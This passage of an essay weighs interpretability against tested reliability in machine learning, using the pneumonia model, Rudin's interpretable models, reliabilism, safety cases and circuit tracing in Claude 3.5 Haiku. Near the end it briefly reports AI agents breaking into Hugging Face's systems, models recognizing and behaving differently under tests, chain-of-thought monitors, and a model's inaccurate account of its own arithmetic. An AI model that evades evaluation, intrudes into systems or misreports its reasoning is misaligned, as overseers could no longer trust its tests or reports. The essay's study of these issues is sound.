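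Checking the network's predictions one at a time might not have revealed the problem. If a doctor compared predictions with outcomes, a low-risk rating for an asthmatic patient who survived would look correct. Asthma is also only one of 46 facts about each patient, so its effect on a single prediction is easy to miss. The doctor could enter the same patient with and without asthma and see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but she would have to suspect asthma first.

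A justification based on the records could fail in the same way. A hospital might adopt the standard that it treats people as outpatients if comparable patients rarely died, and then use accurate figures to show that asthmatic patients rarely died. But a justification that listed asthma among the reasons for sending someone home would alarm most doctors. The case therefore counts mainly against justifications that ignore what the model computed. The network could have harmed patients, but the researchers never used it on them.

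### Reading and editing curves

The readable model in the 2015 work was a generalized additive model. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it into log-odds. β₀ is a baseline, x₁ to xₚ are the patient's features, and each f is a curve that shows how many points a feature adds or subtracts at each value. Caruana and colleagues also allowed some terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which depend on two features. A reader can view each of these as a heat map. They call the result a GA2M. The pneumonia model had one term for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs of features.

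The loan formula is a special case in which every curve is a straight line. Straight lines can give absurd results at the extremes. For example, thirty years in a job adds 9 points to an applicant's score, enough to cancel six missed payments. A curve for job tenure could instead rise for the first five years and then level off.

The pneumonia model starts each patient at a baseline score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent chance of death. The age curve adds 0.35 at age 86, which raises the chance to about 14 percent. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises it to 30 percent or more. A doctor can compare each curve with what she knows. She can also check the heat maps, which show how pairs of features affect risk. In the one for age and cancer, the youngest cancer patients have the highest risk, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones.

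Some curves revealed problems with the data. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and Caruana and colleagues found that this was because no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered 0 for anyone whose heart rate they considered normal, and 91 percent of patients had a 0.

Editing is simple because each curve averages zero across the training patients, so removing one doesn't shift the average prediction. An expert can flatten the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, because the curves for related features, such as wheezing, could change to pick up the same pattern.

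But the expert has to decide how much risk asthma should add, and can't determine this from the records because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. The repair may even lower the model's measured accuracy, since asthmatic patients in the test records died less often than other patients. A hospital that chose between the two versions by test score alone could choose the dangerous original.

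Additive models also become hard to read as they grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues trained a model with more than 4,000 terms. They examined three patients and showed the six terms that added most to each one's risk, rather than going through every term. This is a sensible way to explain a prediction, but it again has the weakness of checking cases one at a time, because a pattern like the asthma rule could be in a term that nobody has looked at.

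### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organizations should use inherently interpretable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for people to understand.

She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box perfectly. If it did, it would be a readable model with the same outputs, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. This argument works well against explanations that try to imitate a whole model, but less well against narrower ones. In the loan example, the counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would have been approved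 if her debt payments had been under 32.5 percent of her income. That is exactly true of the model, though it couldn't replace the model.

Her practical objections draw on COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which the judge is supposed to weigh separately, but a judge who can't see the formula may not know it is left out. The tool also needs more than 130 entries about each person. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error.

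Rudin compares COMPAS with three rules that a program called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. On the Broward County data, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions of both kinds. CORELS finds such lists by minimizing

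share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The setting λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Point-scoring systems apply the same idea to weighted sums. Each weight must be a small whole number, so a person can add up the score by hand. Rudin describes one that predicts arrest within three years of release. A person gets a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being aged 18 to 24, and loses a point for being 40 or older. Two other items also count toward the score. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent. Doctors have long written such systems themselves, but choosing good whole numbers is hard. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before an algorithm helped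 him.

The three rules are easy to read but can still be hard to defend, since they predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record and no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A court could see this immediately and refuse to use them. COMPAS is also a less useful comparison than it seems. Rudin notes that experts designed it without standard machine learning, and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is good evidence against secrecy and needless length, but it doesn't show that a few rules can replace a complicated learned model.

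Rudin proposes two possible mandates. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would make organizations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even the weaker mandate would force organizations to try interpretable methods, which she thinks many don't do. Building an interpretable model takes more computation and expertise, and a company can't easily charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy.

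### Explaining in order to question

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, also want people to examine what models have learned, but they don't think this requires simple models. They divide work on explanation into two cultures, blue and red, named after the defending and attacking teams in computer security. Blue explanations are for customers and patients, and should be simple and support trust and legal rights. Red explanations help developers and auditors find faults, so they can be complicated but must be faithful to the model. Finding the asthma rule would count as red work. Biecek and Samek think researchers have neglected the red kind.

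They think Rudin's criticism applies to explanations that mask a bad model, but not to explanations people use to test one. They also reject her division of models into interpretable ones and black boxes. They argue that a model with as few as ten parameters is difficult to analyze, and that calling it transparent can create the illusion that it is correct and unbiased. The loan example supports their view, since a reader will spot a postcode term among four terms but could easily miss it among four hundred.

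*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* likewise holds that explanations should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, and that designers should not build them to win people over. It adds that an explanation needs a stated purpose, because purposes conflict. Suppose a lender's model would have approved an applicant if she were ten years younger. This is useless as advice on getting a loan next year, so a method designed to give advice would leave age out. But she would need to know it if she suspected age discrimination, and a lender that gave only helpful advice could conceal her best ground for a complaint.

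The disagreement with Rudin is over two practical questions. The first is whether methods applied to a complicated model would reveal the faults that are easy to see in an interpretable one. The second is how much accuracy people lose by insisting on an interpretable model. If they lose very little, they have little reason to risk using a complicated one.

### What readability costs in accuracy

There is a theoretical reason to expect that requiring an interpretable model will lose little accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses describe the same event differently. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is below some threshold.

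*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. In outline, suppose every complicated model has a simpler one within a small distance δ, where distance measures how different two models are. A large Rashomon set has room for many balls of radius δ whose centres are at least 2δ apart. Each ball contains a simpler model, so the more balls fit, the more simple and accurate models there are. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise in the world makes the set larger. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on luck, so many different formulas will predict it about equally well.

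The argument relies heavily on the assumption that a simpler model is always nearby, which may be false for a given problem. A simpler model also isn't necessarily readable, since it could be, for example, a polynomial of lower degree. The argument gives no method for finding the model, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* offers the rule of thumb that a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset.

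The experimental results for data in tables are mostly encouraging. These are the AUC scores from Caruana and colleagues' two hospital tasks, where random forests and LogitBoost are the black boxes:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
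| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin, whose own team entered an additive model instead and won a prize for it, reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on the credit data.

More recent comparisons cover many more datasets. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, a current version of the GA2M, had the highest average AUC at 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used black boxes that add up many decision trees, scored 0.9174 and 0.9168. But the explainable boosting machine's lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. Judging from the averages, LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the 24 real ones, which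 is too small a difference to matter for most purposes. The two most compact readable models trailed the top three by 0.006 to 0.014, so making a model more compact lowered AUC more than making it additive did.

The loss in performance can be much larger with other readable models. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.942, a decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression 0.476. The paper's own neural network, designed to be interpretable, scored 0.878. XGBoost beat the best readable model on six of the seven datasets, by 0.004 to 0.064. The comparison didn't include an explainable boosting machine, which might have narrowed the gap.

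Training time is another drawback. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that the ones that explicitly look for the shortest model take significantly longer to train. In regression tasks, where the model predicts a quantity such as income, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short equations did best.

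Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict is therefore well supported for tables of meaningful features, which is what a lender has. Still, requiring a readable model does sometimes reduce accuracy. She also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss a benefit of interpretability, since people who can read a model use what they learn to improve the data. When she helped predict electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

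Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow. She reports that it is about as accurate as the original network. People can follow the comparisons, but the network still learned the measure of similarity.

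### Patterns that are not causes

A reader of an additive model may mistake its curves for facts about causes. Murdoch and colleagues warn that interpretable machine learning cannot establish whether a relationship is causal. The asthma rule is an obvious example, and people caught the mistake because they already knew that asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. Where nobody knows the right answer, a false pattern can look like a discovery. The pneumonia model's age curve jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump could reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and that the second might come from doctors treating the very old differently or be an artefact of the model.

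The pattern can also depend on which other variables the model includes. Murdoch and colleagues describe the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which an analysis by the university's own research office gave being Asian a weight of −0.418, a statistically significant association with a lower chance of admission. When the university's expert added certain other variables, the association was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues consider the analyses on both sides flawed, because such tests can at most establish an association.

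The Rashomon effect makes this worse. If many different models fit the records equally well, the one a lender reads is only one of several possible accounts of its borrowers. Murdoch and colleagues describe a readable model that predicts strokes accurately with seven if-then rules, but the rules can change significantly when someone retrains it. The rules are therefore a poor way to learn about strokes, even though they show what that model will predict for a patient.

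This objection limits what people can learn from a readable model, but they still have reason to want one. Someone checking a model needs to know which patterns it relies on, whether or not they are causes. Whether a pattern is harmful depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) points out in his slides that the unrepaired pneumonia model is right for an insurer, which wants to predict deaths given the care patients normally get. It is wrong for deciding who gets that care.

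### Readable to whom

The other objection is that a model an expert can read may mean nothing to the person it affects. A loan applicant might understand a page of curves no better than a neural network. Biecek and Samek doubt that all users want to read explanations or are able to. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of policy applications which found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. Murdoch and colleagues include this point in their standard of relevancy, under which a patient, a doctor and a statistician may each need a different interpretation of the same model.

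Defenders can reply that an interpretable model can protect people who never read it. An asthmatic patient is safer if a doctor finds and removes the asthma rule, even if the patient never sees the model. But this depends on the reader having a reason to look for faults. The pneumonia researchers wanted to find dangerous rules, whereas a lender's analyst might see that the postcode term improves predictions and leave it in. Interpretability protects the applicant only if someone who would object to that term can also read the model.

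## The case that tested reliability is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than fifty years, and why it helps is still uncertain. Patients had good reason to take both drugs anyway, because trials and long experience showed that they worked. People who would require only tested reliability from machine learning would apply the same standard there. They think an output deserves acceptance if the process that produced it is usually right, and that testing is the way to find out whether it is.

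### Drugs that worked and theories that failed

Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed lung cancer and died more often than the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never receive approval for any use, although most presumably had a plausible theory behind them.

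If theories fail this often, a doctor who chooses a less accurate model because she can follow its reasoning may be harming her patients for an explanation of little value. The strength of this argument depends on how much less accurate the readable model is. The difference is usually small for tables of meaningful features, so the argument is weak there. It is stronger for medical images, where readable models are harder to build.

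The comparison with drugs also suggests how to regulate models. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and they could approve a model only for the decisions it has been tested on. Developers would test it on data from several places, run a trial comparing it with current practice, and keep checking it afterwards. But most models never go through anything like a drug trial, and a trial can itself put patients at risk. A trial of the pneumonia model would have exposed the asthma rule only by sending some asthmatic patients home.

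The philosopher Maya Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justification or preventing discrimination. She concludes that they should pursue those ends directly, since reading the model is only one way to achieve them. An auditor who suspected the invented lender of penalizing certain postcodes could submit pairs of applications that differed only in postcode and compare the results. This test works on any model, readable or not, but the auditor must already suspect postcodes to run it.

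### What makes a process reliable

This view is based on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They illustrate reliabilism with espresso. If a reliable machine made your first good cup, you can infer that the next will probably be good too, which you couldn't do if an unreliable machine had made the first one by luck.

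Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are true most of the time. He means more by this than a good track record. The algorithm must have a propensity to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. Since nobody can observe a propensity directly, people have to infer it from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types:

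- Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, the handling of errors, checks against real data, and whether similar methods have succeeded or failed before.
- Scientific practice covers whether the program's concepts and categories fit what experts in the subject know.
- The social construction of reliability covers whether other people have replicated, tested and debated the results.

None of these requires anyone to inspect the model's internals. Durán thinks inspecting them can't justify an output, because it is circular to defend an output by pointing to the functions that produced it.

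The second type of indicator matters most in Durán's main example. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954. Durán treats this as if it meant that about 95 percent of the classifications were correct, but AUC measures how well the network ranks criminals above non-criminals. To check that the network hadn't just memorized the photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about what guessing would give. Durán denies that these results justify believing that anyone is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories had no connection to research on either.

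This verdict is surely right, but it isn't obvious that a reliabilist is entitled to it. If the network kept sorting new faces correctly, its outputs would be true most of the time, which is how Durán defines reliability. He doubts that the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set of photographs, but more testing would reveal that problem if it exists. If the problem is instead that the categories make no sense, no amount of testing would be enough, and computational reliabilism demands much more than tests.

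Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in only one place. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program for diagnosing and treating cancer, which had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. This is imperfect evidence of unreliability, since the local doctors could have been wrong. Durán also admits that he has no complete account of how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. Two people who accept his theory could therefore disagree about whether to trust the same system.

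Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, restate the theory for cases in which a person makes a prediction with a model's help. A patient or regulator is then justified in accepting the prediction if the whole procedure is reliable, including the person's part. So if a loan officer can overrule the invented model, the lender has to test the officer and the model together, because the two may do worse together than the model would alone. Ferrario and colleagues also add more specific indicators of reliability, such as tests at outside institutions, separate results for subgroups, rules for when the system should decline to answer, and monitoring after each update. They treat reliability as a matter of degree, and no single indicator guarantees it.

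### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose that the lender's payslip-reading program gets a share p of payslips wrong. If the lender tests it on n payslips chosen independently, the chance that it makes no mistakes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails on 0.1 percent of payslips has a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0497, of getting through a test of 3,000 without a mistake. A program with a higher failure rate is even less likely to do so. If the lender sees no mistakes, it can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. The main attraction of testing is that the lender can reach this conclusion without knowing anything about how the program works.

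The result applies only to payslips like those in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 were handwritten, the absence of failures among them shows only that the failure rate for handwritten payslips is below about 10 percent. The payslips also need to be independent of one another. If all 3,000 came from a dozen employers, each with its own layout, the lender has run something closer to a dozen tests than 3,000.

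*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018) shows that even a very large test can overstate how well a system will perform elsewhere. John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on images from two American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. The network's AUC was 0.931 on images held back from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

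The researchers suspected that the network was partly recognizing the hospital. A network could identify which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia on the combined test. The researchers then varied the training data so that pneumonia was either equally common in both systems or ten times as common in one. The imbalance raised the score on images from those two systems but not on images from Indiana.

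It is fair to count this case in favour of testing, since images from a third hospital system exposed the problem without anyone having to read the network's weights. But the first test, on roughly 30,000 images, did not reveal the problem. The researchers had to know to try a new site, and testing at a fourth might reveal another problem.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) draws a related distinction between justified belief and knowledge. A model's accuracy over the relevant situations is the probability that a belief based on its output is true, so high accuracy seems to justify the belief. Knowledge may also require what philosophers call safety, which means roughly that the person could not easily have been wrong. A doctor who relied on the X-ray network at Mount Sinai might have a true belief about a patient, but could easily have been wrong if the same patient had gone to a different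 hospital.

Testing also requires a correct answer to compare with the output, and the lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Even a long record of good predictions about borrowers is therefore little evidence that the refusals are correct. The lender could test them by approving a random sample of applicants below the threshold and seeing how many default, but it would have to pay for the defaults.

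### Reliable, but on grounds nobody should use

Suppose the lender runs that experiment and finds that its postcode term makes the predictions more accurate. That would not settle whether it may refuse people because of where they live. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* separates the epistemic justification for using a model, which concerns whether its outputs are reliable, from the moral justification, which concerns such things as fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected. Epistemic justification is something like a precondition for moral justification, since a model that is often wrong will almost inevitably treat people unfairly, but a reliable model can still be unfair.

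A model can also reliably predict the wrong thing. The same paper mentions models that use the cost of a patient's health care as a measure of how much care she needs. Such a model could predict costs very accurately and still give a low score to a very sick woman who has rarely been able to see a doctor. Testing it on more patients wouldn't reveal the problem if the test also used costs as the correct answer.

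Ferrario and colleagues try to address this by counting the fairness of a system's predictions among their indicators of reliability. This makes their theory more plausible as a guide to what people should accept, but it also makes "reliable" a partly moral term. Someone still has to argue that costs are a poor measure of need, or that a postcode is an improper reason for a refusal. A reliabilist who asks for that argument is asking for a justification in much the same sense as Górski.

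### One refusal and a success rate

The applicant in the loan example wants to know whether the lender was right to refuse her in particular. If the lender answers that its model is right 95 percent of the time, she may feel that it has not answered her question.

The reliabilist can reply that a rate is often the best evidence anyone has about a single case. A nurse who reads a thermometer has no separate proof that today's reading is correct, but she is justified in believing it because thermometers of that kind are usually accurate. The lender's justification, that 30 in 100 comparable borrowers defaulted, is also a rate.

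This reply answers the complaint that rates are irrelevant to individuals, but it doesn't account for why the lender's figure was useful. The figure came with a comparison group, so she could object that the group ignored her clean payment record. An overall success rate gives her no such detail to correct.

A reliabilist can't defend a prediction of default as "usually right", because most people in the applicant's position would have repaid. She can defend the estimate of a 30 percent risk if people with that estimate default about 30 percent of the time. But no test of the model's accuracy can justify the lender's policy of refusing anyone whose estimated risk is above 10 percent.

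In response to the applicant's complaint, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes assessing a model's reliability from contesting a particular decision. Experts assess the evidence that the model is reliable, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. To contest a decision, the applicant needs information about her own case, and she should have to show only a serious possibility of error to get a review. According to the paper, Dishaw disagrees and thinks that justifying an algorithmic decision must include giving the reasons for it. On either view, a lender that published only test results would not give her the information she needs.

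### Arguing for a whole system

Engineers in safety-critical industries rarely present test results on their own. They put them into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. When the subject is safety, it is called a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the payslip reader, the main claim might be that it is accurate enough for the lender to use on loan applications. The lender could support this with four narrower claims:

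- The program rarely misreads a payslip. The evidence is the clean test on 3,000 payslips.
- Future payslips will resemble the tested ones. The evidence is that the lender drew the test at random from recent applications, and that the program passes unfamiliar layouts to an officer.
- A misreading will seldom change a decision. The evidence is a record of how often officers caught planted errors.
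- The lender will notice if the program gets worse. The evidence is a monthly check of a random sample.

The second claim is the one that failed for the X-ray network. Writing the claim down gives critics something specific to challenge, though it doesn't make the claim true. In this sense an assurance case is a justification, but for using the system rather than for any single output.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method University of York researchers published in 2021, guides developers through building such a case. It has six stages: setting the scope, setting the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and an argument that it is good enough. In the data stage, for example, they have to argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.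 A developer doing this for the X-ray network would have had to explain why pneumonia was about thirty times as common in one hospital system's images as in the other's.

Industries with long experience of certification don't treat testing as sufficient either. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) brings together specialists from the aircraft, railway and car industries. It points out that data essentially determine how a machine-learning component behaves, whereas ordinary software follows instructions. It lists explainability among the main challenges for certification, along with estimating probabilities of failure and having representative data.

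AI companies have recently begun to adopt the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On September 28, 2026, about two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

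According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. One recommendation is that developers track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking a run. This matters for the view that tests are enough, because the calculation for the payslip reader assumes that the program behaves the same way in the test as in use. If a model can detect a test and behaves differently during it, 3,000 clean tests may be almost no evidence of how it will behave in use.

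In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases as a process. It also said it relied on monitors that look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's actions and in its chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its answer. A safety case that depends on such monitors has to include the claim that the reasoning text is a good guide to what the model will do, and counting correct outputs can't establish that.

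## Whether the relationships inside large neural networks can be read

A lender that scores applicants from a table of figures can choose a readable model and usually lose little accuracy. If it wants software that reads applicants' letters and answers questions about them, it needs a large neural network, because no other kind of model does this well. To meet an interpretability requirement, someone would then have to extract the learned relationships from a network that nobody designed to be readable. Researchers can now do this for some relationships in some language models, but are far from doing it for a whole model.

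### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and many neurons transform the information at each token. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs a number called its activation.

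Developers can look up every weight and activation. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. They call this superposition.

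Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to represent three concepts. Concept A produces the activations (1, 0), concept B produces (0, 1), and concept C produces (0.6, 0.8). Someone who watched only the first neuron would see it respond to both A and C, and might conclude that it had no clear meaning. The concepts are easier to tell apart as patterns across both neurons.

### Splitting activity into features

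A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find such patterns. It has many more units, called features, than the layer has neurons. (These differ from the features of the loan model, which are facts about an applicant.) It converts the layer's activations x into feature activations f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The autoencoder learns the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

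‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large if the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activation of the features. λ controls the strength of this penalty. Researchers also have to limit the size of the weights in W₂, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂.

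In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could describe the activations (0.6, 0.8) as concept C at strength 1, or as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.8. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the first has a penalty of λ and the second 1.4λ, so training favours C. This reading would be wrong if A and B were both present. The method assumes that only a few concepts are active at once.

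People then label each feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas and another to harmful requests.

To follow a computation from layer to layer, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the work the neurons do, rather than rebuilding the activations at one point. Each of its features reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and all later ones. The objective again has two parts, summed over the layers:

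‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here y is the neurons' output, ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of it, aᵢ is a feature's activation and ‖wᵢ‖ is the size of its outgoing weights. The tanh function levels off, so the penalty increases little when a feature that is already strongly active becomes more active. The setting c controls how soon the function levels off.

Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active for each token, which is few enough for people to study. But the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7 percent on a normalized scale.

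### How the model adds 36 and 59

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one answer, and through which other features. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They run the model on a prompt and record which transcoder features are active.
2. They keep the attention patterns fixed as they were on that prompt, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The combined system then gives exactly the same output as the model.
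3. They calculate the strength of each connection by multiplying the activation of the source feature by the weight between it and the target. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections.
4. They remove connections and features that hardly affect the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by a fifth.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

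Lindsey and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two main paths at once. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method, which is the one taught in school. The researchers also traced the answer within the longer conversation that included the question, and found the same features.

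The model's reply is a good justification of its answer, because carrying is a sound method and anyone who follows the steps can confirm that the answer is 95. But it is wrong as an explanation of what the model computed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The reply would satisfy someone who wanted only a correct sum, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what the model had learned.

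The graph also led to the discovery that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in texts unrelated to arithmetic exercises, which nobody would have learned from the reply. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. The definition of interpretability covers this kind of knowledge, because it concerns a relationship that the model has learned and uses in many places.

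### Changing a feature to test a reading

A graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, and the imitation may compute the same output in a different way. To test whether the model itself works as the graph suggests, researchers change a feature's activity inside the model and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

Ameisen and colleagues set the feature for "ends in 6" to the negative of its usual value. If the two-path account is right, this should change the last digit of the sum but not its rough size. The model answered 98. When they did the same to the feature for "ends in 9" instead, the model answered 91. These results support the separation into two paths but do not fully explain the digits. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 1, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. In the journal example, replacing the feature for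 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

The same approach works on facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly output "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

A medical example is closer to the decisions for which people demand interpretability. The researchers gave the model the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, pain under her right ribs and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model's answer was visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not named in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer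 changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. A doctor could use this as evidence that a suspected diagnosis of preeclampsia led to the first answer. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the graph did not show clearly whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses.

These interventions are fairly blunt. Researchers usually change a group of features together, often in the layers where the change has the greatest effect, and sometimes they have to push a feature well beyond its normal range. To get the model to produce a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength. A successful intervention shows that a feature *can* affect the answer in the predicted direction, but it is weaker evidence about how much the feature contributes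 when nobody interferes.

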